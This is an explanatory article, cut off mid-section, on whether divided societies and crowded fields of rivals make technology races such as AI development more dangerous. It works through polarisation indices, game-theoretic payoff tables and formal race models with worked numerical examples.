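# Social fragmentation and collective risk-taking in technology races

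## What does it mean for a divided society to race harder?

A technology race is a competition in which reaching a capability first brings a large advantage. The racers may be states, armed services, firms or laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop nuclear weapons, and many people describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another race. Precautions take time, so a racer that tests carefully falls behind one that does not. This is called the safety-speed trade-off. An accident or a weapon can also harm people outside the race. A danger to all racers and bystanders, whoever causes it, is a shared risk.

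A population or a field of competitors is socially fragmented when it is divided into groups that have their own identities, organise separately and make their own decisions. One contested claim about technology races is that societies split by region, ethnicity, class or ideology pursue dangerous technologies more aggressively than united ones.

The claim that a divided society races harder has no obvious single author, but there are looser warnings. The EA Forum's *Political polarization*, a topic page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests that polarisation may contribute to conditions that make suffering on a vast scale more likely, including malevolent leadership and societal breakdown. It adds that polarisation may restrict research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Such warnings often rest on the worry that a polarised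 democracy will fail and that whoever takes power will have reasons to build dangerous technology quickly. Other writers warn only of the harm to democracy. SDG Action's *Stopping polarization from destroying democracy* associates the erosion of democracy with "pernicious" polarisation, in which each camp sees the other as an existential threat and compromise comes to feel dangerous. Extending this argument to weapons or AI is an inference.

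Put as something one could check, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. A division exists.
2. The division changes what leaders or groups want, or what they can agree on.
3. They then accept more risk or move faster.
4. The total danger rises.

Any link after the first can break. A faction may hate its opponents but have no interest in missiles. A government may want to race but fail to pass a budget. A racer that speeds up might even lower the total danger if its lead persuades everyone else to drop out. If each of the last three links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 34% chance.

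No study appears to have tested the whole chain from social division to risk-taking in technology races. Researchers have studied individual links, but in the best-developed statistical work on division, the outcome is civil war, which is very different from reckless engineering.

"Division" also covers two different situations. A race can have more racers, or more hostile ones, as when part of a laboratory's staff leaves to found a competitor. Or a single racer can be divided internally, like a country whose parties loathe each other but which still has one government and one army. The political scientist Jervis noted in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that rival states have no institution above them that can make and enforce law. Groups inside one country usually do have one, though they may fight over who controls it. Without further argument, evidence about one situation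 is therefore only weak evidence about the other.

### Measuring division

Economists mostly use two numbers to describe how divided a population is, both calculated from each group's share s of the population.

The fractionalisation index is the chance that two people drawn at random belong to different groups:

F = 1 − Σs²

The polarisation index peaks when two groups of equal size face each other:

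P = 4 × Σs²(1 − s)

Take ten groups of 10% each. Every squared share is 0.01, the ten of them add up to 0.1, and fractionalisation is 0.9. For polarisation, each group contributes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, the ten contributions come to 0.09, and multiplying by four gives 0.36. The same arithmetic for two other societies gives:

| Groups | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
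| Ten of 10% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| One of 90%, one of 10% | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The ten-group society is the most divided of these by fractionalisation, but by polarisation it ties with a society where nine people in ten belong to the same group. The two indices always rank two-group societies in the same order, because polarisation is then exactly twice fractionalisation, but they can rank societies differently once there are three or more groups. For n groups of equal size, fractionalisation is 1 − 1/n and polarisation is 4(n − 1)/n², so each group beyond the second raises fractionalisation and lowers polarisation. This happens because the polarisation formula has an extra s, which gives large groups more weight than their share of the population and small groups less.

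*Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2005) compared how well ethnic fractionalisation and ethnic polarisation account for civil wars in 138 countries between 1960 and 1999. Fractionalisation on its own fell just short of statistical significance. Polarisation had a clear effect, and when both were included in the same regression, the effect of fractionalisation nearly disappeared. A rise in polarisation from the average of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubled the estimated probability of conflict. In Guatemala, where the population was 55% Ladino, 42% Maya and 3% other groups, fractionalisation was a middling 0.52 but polarisation was 0.96, close to the maximum.

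Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's explanation draws on earlier work about coordination. A rebellion needs many people to act together, which is easier for one large minority than for nine small ones. Something similar could be true of a technology programme, but it isn't safe to assume so.

The statistical result is also less settled than it looks. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011) pointed out in *Ethnicity and Conflict* that polarisation forms an upside-down U when plotted against fractionalisation. A regression that let the effect of fractionalisation rise and then fall might therefore have worked as well as one that used the polarisation index. They argued that, without a theory, the data can't show which reading is right. *Ethnic diversity and conflict*, a later article, still says it is unresolved whether diversity itself or a particular pattern of it matters.

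Esteban and colleagues had a theory to offer. In their model, groups spend effort to win a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Part of the prize is private, such as oil money or government jobs, which the winners divide among themselves. The rest is public, such as political power or cultural dominance, and the losers have to live under whatever the winner decides. The intensity of conflict then comes out at roughly

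α × [λP + (1 − λ)F]

plus two terms that shrink as the population grows. Here λ is the public share of the prize, and α is the weight that each person gives to the rest of their own group. (P in this formula also takes account of how far apart the groups' preferences lie, which the simpler index ignores.) So polarisation matters more when the winner gets to set the rules for everybody, and fractionalisation matters more when the winner gets a pile of money. Group cohesion multiplies both. If people care little about their own group, α is close to zero and the divisions do hardly anything.

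Esteban and colleagues tested the formula on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that both indices were significant, polarisation more strongly. The model describes civil conflict, so applying it to technology is a guess, but a useful one, because a decisive weapon resembles a public prize and research contracts resemble a private one. A country with two big blocs might then fight hardest over who commands the weapon, while a country of many small groups might fight over where to build the factory.

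The fractionalisation index can describe a field of racers as well as a society. As Montalvo and Reynal-Querol note, it is closely related to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Fractionalisation is 1 minus that index, so a race between two equal superpowers scores 0.5 and one between ten equal laboratories scores 0.9. Working out whether ten racers are more dangerous than two requires models of races.

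### Diversity without hostility

Neither index, in its basic form, measures how the groups feel about each other. Korea and Sri Lanka both score 0.72 on religious polarisation in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data, but only Sri Lanka had a civil war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol attribute this to Korea's higher religious fractionalisation (0.79, against 0.49 in Sri Lanka), which they say makes it harder for any side to organise. That may be right, but it is at least as natural to suspect that the two countries' religious groups regarded each other differently, which can't be determined from group sizes.

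The Social Science Research Council's review of research on American politics, *"Vicious, Hateful, and Divisive" Partisans*, makes a similar distinction between ideological polarisation, in which policy opinions move apart, and affective polarisation, in which people come to dislike the other side. There is much stronger evidence that affective polarisation has grown than that ideological polarisation has. People who loathe the opposing party often hold moderate opinions on policy, and some people with radical opinions feel quite warmly toward their opponents. Jost, Baldassarri and Druckman (2022), in *Cognitive–motivational mechanisms of political polarization in social-communicative contexts*, likewise treat competing visions of a good society as a normal part of democracy and see the danger in an "us versus them" mentality.

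Hostility between factions seems more likely than policy disagreement to make a society race harder for a technology. Policy disagreement gives a government reasons to argue about a weapon, but a faction that fears the other side has a reason to want the weapon first, or to want its opponents kept away from it. A study that counts ethnic groups and finds no effect on risk-taking has tested only the weaker version of the idea, because the number of groups doesn't measure how hostile they are to each other.

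### Why racers take risks that none of them wants

A collective action problem is enough to explain why rivals race recklessly when all could gain from restraint, even if their society isn't divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines this as a situation in which everyone does better if all act in some way than if none do, but conflicting interests threaten to produce a worse result for all. In the usual example, pollution, each factory keeps all the money it saves by dumping its waste but bears only a small part of the damage. A racer that skips a safety test is in much the same position, because it gets the full benefit of the time saved while a disaster would harm everyone.

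The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its first book-length treatment in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that it gets worse as groups grow, because each member's contribution matters less and more people can leave the work to others. He also argued that in a democracy, tightly knit minorities tend to prevail over a loosely connected majority. This second point applies to divisions inside a racer, where an armed service or industry that stands to gain from a dangerous programme is small and well organised, while the people who would suffer from an accident are numerous and scattered.

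Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the problem more precise. Suppose two racers each choose to be careful or fast. The table below shows their payoffs, using invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the racer whose choices label the rows, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
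| --- | --- | --- |
| **Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Fast** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, going fast yields 5 instead of 4. If the rival goes fast, going fast yields 2 instead of 0. Both racers therefore go fast and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Fast against fast is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains as an outcome where no player would have benefited by changing only its own move.

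In the next case, the payoff for outrunning a careful rival is 3 instead of 5, perhaps because winning hastily carries a serious risk of disaster for the winner too.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an assurance game, which philosophers also call a stag hunt. Each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. Mutual care and mutual haste are now both Nash equilibria, and which one the racers reach depends on what they believe about each other. With these numbers, a racer that thinks its rival has probability p of being careful expects a payoff of 4p from being careful and 2 + p from going fast. Being careful is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A racer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so assumes even odds, will go fast.

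Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game determines what division could plausibly change. In a prisoner's dilemma, two racers would both go fast even if they trusted each other completely, so more suspicion makes no difference. In an assurance game, a modest loss of confidence that the others will be careful can change the outcome. Adding racers can cause that loss. If a single fast racer is enough to ruin things for the rest, and each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%, just under the threshold. Divisions inside a rival can also reduce confidence if they make its promises look likely to lapse at the next change of government.

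Jervis used the stag hunt to argue that states may all be content with the world as it is and still fail to preserve it. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* lists conditions for cooperation that include small losses from being exploited, large gains from mutual cooperation, and an expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. Division most obviously threatens this expectation, but hostility can also change the payoffs. A racer that dreads its rival's victury considers being left behind worse, so it needs more confidence that the rival will be careful before care is worthwhile. In the assurance game above, if its payoff for being careful against a fast rival drops from 0 to −3, the chance that the rival is careful has to exceed five sixths instead of two thirds.

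### The case that unity is worse, or that division paralyses

There are two serious rivals to the original claim, and both predict that divided societies will race less.

The unity hypothesis holds that united societies take greater risks because nobody objects. A dangerous programme needs money, secrecy and a test site. Where opposition parties, regions or a hostile press can obstruct it, somebody is likely to ask what happens if it goes wrong. But a country can look united either because its people agree or because those who would object have no way to be heard. According to the Social Science Research Council's review, the low partisan animosity of the mid-twentieth-century United States rested partly on keeping Americans of colour from voting. This second kind of unity probably removes more of the checks on risk.

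The paralysis hypothesis concerns a divided society's capacity to race. A weapons programme is a collective project whose costs each group would rather leave to the others, so the problem Olson described can hinder racing as well as restraint. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol mention an older argument that innovations spread less easily in heterogeneous societies, especially where groups are in conflict. If that is right, a badly divided country may want to race but be unable to.

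These hypotheses could each be right about different countries. A country split into two large, cohesive blocs might race hard while one split into ten small groups builds nothing, and a study that averaged over both would find no effect. The two rival hypotheses also differ in what they imply for the fourth link, the total danger. If objectors slow a divided society down, they may also win real precautions. A paralysed government, however, has trouble passing safety rules for the same reasons it has trouble funding weapons, and private laboratories do not have to wait for it.

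## Do more rivals, or more hostile ones, make a race more dangerous?

In most formal models of technology races, the danger rises with the number of racers and with their hostility to one another. The exceptions depend on what the racers know about each other, who is ahead and who would suffer from a disaster.

### Teams that can skimp on safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later writers on AI races often cite. They designed it for AI, but it fits other technology races too. It has four steps:

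1. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

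The number µ measures how much capability counts compared with dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake a fully careful leader by dropping a little over half of its precautions. If µ is 6, capability usually decides the race.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth about AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

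- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the winner's project works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is εse/µ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, a disaster becomes more likely by ε. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

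1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, and 0 otherwise.

With µ = 0.5, that gives:

| Teams | e = 0.2 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The danger depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so doubling one raises it as much as doubling the other. Five teams with mild enmity are exactly as dangerous as two with moderate enmity. A race with many teams but no enmity is safe. At an enmity of e = 0.05, no team skimps on safety unless there are more than ten teams.

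The algebra also shows why the number of rivals matters. The gain from cutting corners, εse/µ, doesn't contain n. But an extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose missing precautions cause the disaster. Each team therefore expects to lose less by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues stop at e = 1, leaving out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph, though they mention that such teams could exist. This omission matters here because the most alarming accounts of polarisation describe camps that see each other as existential threats. Extending the formula to e = 2 raises the risk for two teams from 0.75 to 0.875. Such teams might also sabotage a rival's safety work, which the model does not include.

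### What the racers know about each other

The results change when teams have more information. The next table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with e = 0.5 and µ = 6, so capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

| Who knows what | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows any capability | 0% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 8.1% | 18.7% |

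In the middle row, more teams make the race safer. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. It therefore skimps on safety if its capability is below 1.5 in a two-team race or below 3 in a five-team race, so each team is more likely to skimp when there are five. But the most capable team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the threshold. That is the case about 6.3% of the time with two teams and only about 3.1% with five. The average chance of disaster in those cases is one third for two teams and one sixth for five, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the figures in the table.

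This exception is narrow, because at this level of enmity five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8. At µ = 0.5, the risk is 86% with five teams and 78% with two.

If all capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At that level, the runner-up would have to cut so many precautions to overtake that it would be no better off winning. The top teams tend to be closer together in a race of five than in a race of two, so the average lead is smaller and the leader takes more risk.

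The case where nobody knows anything is always the safest of the three. Which of the other two is worse depends on enmity and on µ. Armstrong and colleagues call the added danger from knowing more an information hazard, though they acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. Their model assumes that any lead, however small, wins the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a larger chance of victory, so the figures above may be too pessimistic for races where a narrow lead has little effect on who wins.

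A known gap between the racers matters differently if they can wait for the technology to become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

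The two models disagree about ties. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equal teams that know they are equal take no precautions at all, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model, a tie between bitter enemies can be safer than a narrow gap. I would not expect either result to hold everywhere, but both imply that the gap between the top two teams can matter as much as the number of teams behind them.

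Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can encourage competitors to deploy it, which can partly or wholly offset the reduction in risk. Suppose nobody will deploy a weapon with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but somebody will once engineers have cut that chance to 10%. The total risk then rises from zero to 10%. This effect, which they call risk compensation, arises when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.

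### How much racers spend

A racer also chooses how much effort to put in. In the model of civil conflict by Esteban and colleagues, each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Economists call this a contest, and the same model can be used for technology races.

Let P be the prize (no longer the polarisation index), c the cost of a unit of effort, and X the total effort of all racers. A racer that spends x expects P × x/X − cx. One more unit of effort raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², so it goes on spending until P(X − x)/X² = c. If all n racers spend the same amount, x is X/n, and the total is

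X = (n − 1)P/(nc)

With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, two racers spend 50 in total, five spend 80 and ten spend 90. Each racer spends less as racers are added (25, then 16, then 9), but the total rises towards the full value of the prize. Total spending here is the prize multiplied by (n − 1)/n, which is also the fractionalisation index of n equal racers, so in this special case total effort is proportional to fractionalisation.

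To add hostility to the model, suppose a racer loses H whenever a rival wins. It then behaves as if the prize were P + H. With H = 100, two racers together spend 100, which is more than any number of racers would spend without hostility. Going from two racers to infinitely many can at most double total spending, but H has no upper limit. In this model, hostility can therefore increase the danger more than additional rivals can.

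The number of racers also depends on what each expects to gain. Each racer expects to gain P/n² after paying for its effort. That is 25 with two racers and 4 with five, so an entry cost of 5 would keep out the fifth. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion from an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part, and their number is unlikely ever to be very large because the goal is so difficult.

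High spending does not necessarily mean high risk, though, because racers who spent the money on testing would be safe. To connect spending to risk, a model needs a trade-off between safety and speed.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the trade-off between speed and safety in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Firms see enormous value in being first, but AGI could also bring a catastrophe, which the economists call doom. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

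In this model, fragmentation means that more firms split the same industry resources. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

The intuition is clearest starting from a monopoly. A single firm with all the resources will be first whatever it does, so going faster only makes it finish sooner. If it is split in two, each half can also use speed to take the prize from the other, and its own safety work protects people only if it wins. Further splits strengthen both effects. Each firm has more to take from others compared with what it already expects to win, and its own precautions are less likely to matter because it is less likely to win.

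Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, the firms' expected payoff from achieving it is positive. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

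An invented example shows how this can happen. The prize is 100, doom costs every firm 200, and the chance of doom is 40%. A firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. One of five equal firms expects 0.2 × 60 − 80 = −68 if it races, and −80 if it drops out while the others carry on. So all five race, although each would be better off at zero if nobody raced.

This depends on the risk staying the same when one firm leaves. If its exit cut the risk from 40% to 33%, the firm would expect −66 outside the race and would leave. Firms are therefore most likely to be trapped in the race when they believe their own participation makes little difference to the danger, which is easy to believe in a crowded field.

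The policy results are less simple than "fewer firms, less risk":

- **Resources.** Giving each firm more always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. Its effect on the chance of doom changes sign at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources may lower the risk because developers can afford safety alongside new capabilities, so limits on computing power could backfire.
- **Consolidation.** Reducing the number of firms can help. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for those that remain.
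- **Commitment.** If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain.
- **Public entry.** A government project that puts safety before speed can make private rivals more careful. This adds a racer and still lowers the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that such policies improve welfare in some environments. In their model, rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace, which is one reason racing firms might sincerely ask for regulation.

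Competition can also slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. They find a race to the bottom more likely when the firms' technologies are closely correlated.

### When a shared disaster fails to deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that no potential disaster, however large, would frighten racers into stopping if everyone would bear it equally.

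In the model, two racers decide when to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays an investment I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, and otherwise both racers suffer a ruin that costs D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same D term, so it cancels when they are compared. A racer therefore prefers leading to following once V exceeds I/π, however bad the ruin would be. But deploying is worthwhile only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

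With I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 500, the racers deploy once V passes 12.5, but deploying isn't worthwhile until V passes 137.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 262.5 and doesn't change the first. This result comes entirely from the risk being shared. If the ruin fell only on the leader, the follower would get zero, and the leader would wait until V passed 137.5.

Distrust can make a race more dangerous even without hostility. If a racer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, being first has an extra value equal to D, the loss from a disaster, times the difference in safety. With D = 500, a difference of two percentage points is worth 10, which covers the whole investment. Both racers can believe this at once, and a greater fear of disaster then leads them both to deploy earlier.

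Tan proposes making the deployer liable for a disaster and sharing the prize with the loser, but both remedies would have to be large. The liability would have to reach 2D, and with the numbers above, the follower would need about 48% of the prize to close the gap completely.

The weak point in Tan's model is how it defines "following". The follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys now, at the same level of safety. It leaves out the case where both wait and the technology gets safer, even though safety in the model improves with research time. Tan defends this omission by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. Other models let the racers slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose their speed at every moment under a shared risk of disaster.

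### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the risk of disaster is low. People who think restraint is hopeless usually describe it that way.

In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses if neither builds. If one side wins with an AI it can control, it gains W and the loser loses W. The winner loses control with probability q, in which case both sides lose D. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it.

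With W = 100, D = 900 and q = 20%, the payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pause** | 0, 0 | −260, −100 |
| **Build** | −100, −260 | −180, −180 |

If the rival builds, building is better by 80 whatever the value of D, because D cancels out as it does in Tan. If the rival pauses, D counts in full and building is a bad idea. So the essay and Tan can both be right. They differ over whether a racer can reasonably expect its rival to pause.

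A racer who dreads a rival's victory more again needs more confidence before restraint makes sense. Here, the required confidence rises from 44% to about 62% if the harm from losing is 300 instead of 100. But this doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold for q.

Several other writers doubt that racing is always the best reply. According to Tan, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation, makes mutual restraint stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the gains from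 racing may be smaller than its supporters think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, goes further, claiming that shared safety investments become more valuable as more parties join, so institutions could make cooperation the dominant choice.

I find the case for an assurance game persuasive for racers who take the risk seriously, but racers may disagree about how large the risk is. With the same W and D, a racer that puts the risk at 1% expects +90 from building alone, so it will build whatever the others do. A rival that puts the risk at 20% then has to build too. One optimist is therefore enough to start a race, and a larger field is more likely to contain one, even without any hostility.

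### Other assumptions that carry weight

Most of these models make the questionable assumption that the winner takes everything. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller warn against treating the competition as a race that one state will win outright, because that view leads governments to neglect stability along the way. If second place is worth something, racers gain less by rushing and have less to fear from losing. But racers act on what they expect, so even a false belief that the winner takes all can cause much of the same harm.

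In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety affects the risk, but a losing laboratory can also leak a pathogen or lose control of a system. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) includes an extension in which risk grows with the number of firms still active, so extra racers add danger even if nobody changes their behaviour. If five racers each carry an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, compared with 2% for two racers.

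Racers can also be reckless when the risk isn't shared. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to 1,024 racers in which a disaster harms only those who took the risk. Each racer either always follows safety rules or never does, and the more successful behaviour spreads. When the prize can be won quickly and unsafe racers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe behaviour tends to prevail if the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would do better if all were safe.

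Those figures are for a population where everybody competes with everybody. Placing the racers on a grid, so that each competes only with its neighbours, barely reduces unsafe behaviour. It becomes much less common in a scale-free network, where a few racers have many connections and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence a whole population by targeting a small minority of its members. That suggests a field with a few dominant members may be safer than one of the same size whose members are equals. But the result comes from populations of hundreds of racers, and a race between five laboratories or two superpowers is too small to form a network of this kind.

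### Divisions inside a racer

The biggest gap in all these models is that they represent each racer as a single decision-maker, with one estimate of the risk and one safety level. Divisions within a country, even bitter ones between its parties, therefore affect the results only if they change one of the inputs, such as the number of racers, the enmity between them or the size of the prize.

Social fragmentation could add rivals to a race or make the existing ones more hostile. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race between two ignorant teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 has a 50% risk. If a faction leaves one team and starts a third, the risk rises to 67%. If domestic politics instead makes the two teams more hostile to each other, raising e to 0.75, the risk also rises to 67%.

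Hatred between parties at home could raise or lower the value a government places on winning the race. In the contest between two racers with a prize of 100, total effort is 50. If beating the foreign rival would also help one government beat its domestic opponents, and this is worth another 50 to it, total effort rises to 60. But if that government expects its opponents to inherit the weapon and so values it at only 50, total effort falls to 33. None of these models gives a reason to expect one result more than the other.

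## How can divisions inside a country change the risks its government takes?

Research on budgets, empires and wars suggests five ways domestic divisions could lead a government to take more risk, and one important way they could lead it to take less. Hardly any of this research is about technology, so applying it to weapons programmes or laboratories involves some guesswork.

### Local benefits, shared dangers

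A region can gain from a dangerous project while the whole country shares the danger. Suppose a country has five regions, and each can host a project, such as a weapons laboratory, worth 3 to that region. Each project's expected accident damage is 10, spread equally across all five regions. A region suffers only 2 of the expected damage from its own project, so it gains by backing it. Every region does the same, and the country builds all five. Each region then gains 3 but suffers expected damage of 10, 2 from each project. A government that answered to everyone would weigh each project's benefit of 3 against its total expected damage of 10 and refuse it.

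A region that gives up its project while the other four go ahead loses 8 instead of 7, so the regions are in a prisoner's dilemma. If there were only three regions, each would refuse its own project because it would bear 3.3 of the cost, but with four, each would bear 2.5 and accept.

The argument comes from *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981), which set out to explain wasteful public works. In its model, the shared cost is tax. Each of n districts pays 1/n of the tax for every project, so a legislator enlarges the local project until the last unit is worth only 1/n of its cost. Suppose each extra unit costs 1 and is worth 10/x to the district once the project has reached size x. A government counting the full cost would stop at size 10, but legislators from five districts would each stop at 50. Political scientists call this the law of 1/n.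 *Supplementary Materials for "The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending"* (Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues, 2021) points out a further distortion in the model, where legislators count money spent on local firms as a benefit although taxpayers count it as a cost.

The result depends on who decides. Chen and Malhotra (2007) explain in *The Law of k/n* that the original model assumes each legislator alone controls the size of the project in their own district. If the five regions had to vote on all five laboratories as one package, every region would expect to lose 7 and would vote against it. Three regions that voted to fund only their own laboratories would also lose, because each would gain 3 and bear 6 of the cost. But if each laboratory were worth 7 to its region, those three could each gain 1, while the other two would each bear a cost of 6.

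More districts can also mean smaller projects, an effect that Snyder and Primo (2008), in *Public Goods and the Law of 1/n*, analysed. Two forces pull against each other in their model. Extra districts spread the cost of each project more widely, which favours bigger projects. But if the country's population stays the same, each district has fewer people to enjoy its project, so a big one is worth less. When the districts share all costs, the size of each project is proportional to

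n^((2 − β − θ)/(θ − α))

α measures how fast benefits grow with project size, β is higher when users crowd each other less, and θ, which is at least 1, measures how steeply the harm from taxes rises as taxes increase. Projects get larger as the number of districts rises if β + θ is below 2, and smaller if it is above 2. For example, when β is 0.5, they get larger if θ is 1.2 and smaller if θ is 1.8.

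The effect also weakens if districts bear more of the costs of their own projects. In the laboratory example, a region that bore over 30% of its own project's accident cost would turn the project down. The share a region bears depends on the technology. A reactor accident does most of its damage nearby, so the people who get the jobs also run much of the risk. An escaped pathogen or a nuclear war would spread the harm much further, so the law of 1/n should apply best to those risks.

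Legislators do seem to respond to these incentives. The economist Brian Knight studied 1998 votes in the US Congress on funding for transport projects. He found that legislators were more likely to support the projects if their districts received more of the money, and less likely if their districts paid more of the tax. *Distributive politics and electoral incentives* (Aidt and Shvets, 2012) found that legislators in seven US states secured less money for their districts when term limits stopped them from seeking re-election. *Changing the Price of Pork* (1999) found that a 1986 law cut proposed spending on water projects by 35% by making local taxpayers pay a larger share of the cost.

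It's much less clear that these incentives increase total spending. Chen and Malhotra cite a study of American cities in which a 1% larger council was associated with 0.11% to 0.32% more spending per person. But *The Effect of Legislature Size on Public Spending*, by Freire, Mignozzetti and colleagues (2022), combined 30 studies and found no robust effect in either direction. The few studies with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares places just above and below a cut-off, all found that bigger legislatures spent less. One possible reason is that a large package of projects takes effort to pass. Crowley's model in *The Law of 1/n Revisited* (2019) includes this effort and predicts that spending doesn't simply rise in line with the size of the legislature.

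The number of seats in a parliament is a poor measure of social division, because a large parliament can represent a united country. Party divisions may also weaken regional ones. Primo and Snyder, in *Party Strength, the Personal Vote, and Government Spending*, estimate that US states with strong party organisations spend at least 4% less. They argue that candidates who can rely on a party label have less need to win votes with local projects.

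### Bargains that nobody wanted in full

In the laboratory example, everyone ends up worse off and so has a reason to change the rules. A coalition of narrow interests is harder to dislodge because its members can benefit while others bear the losses.

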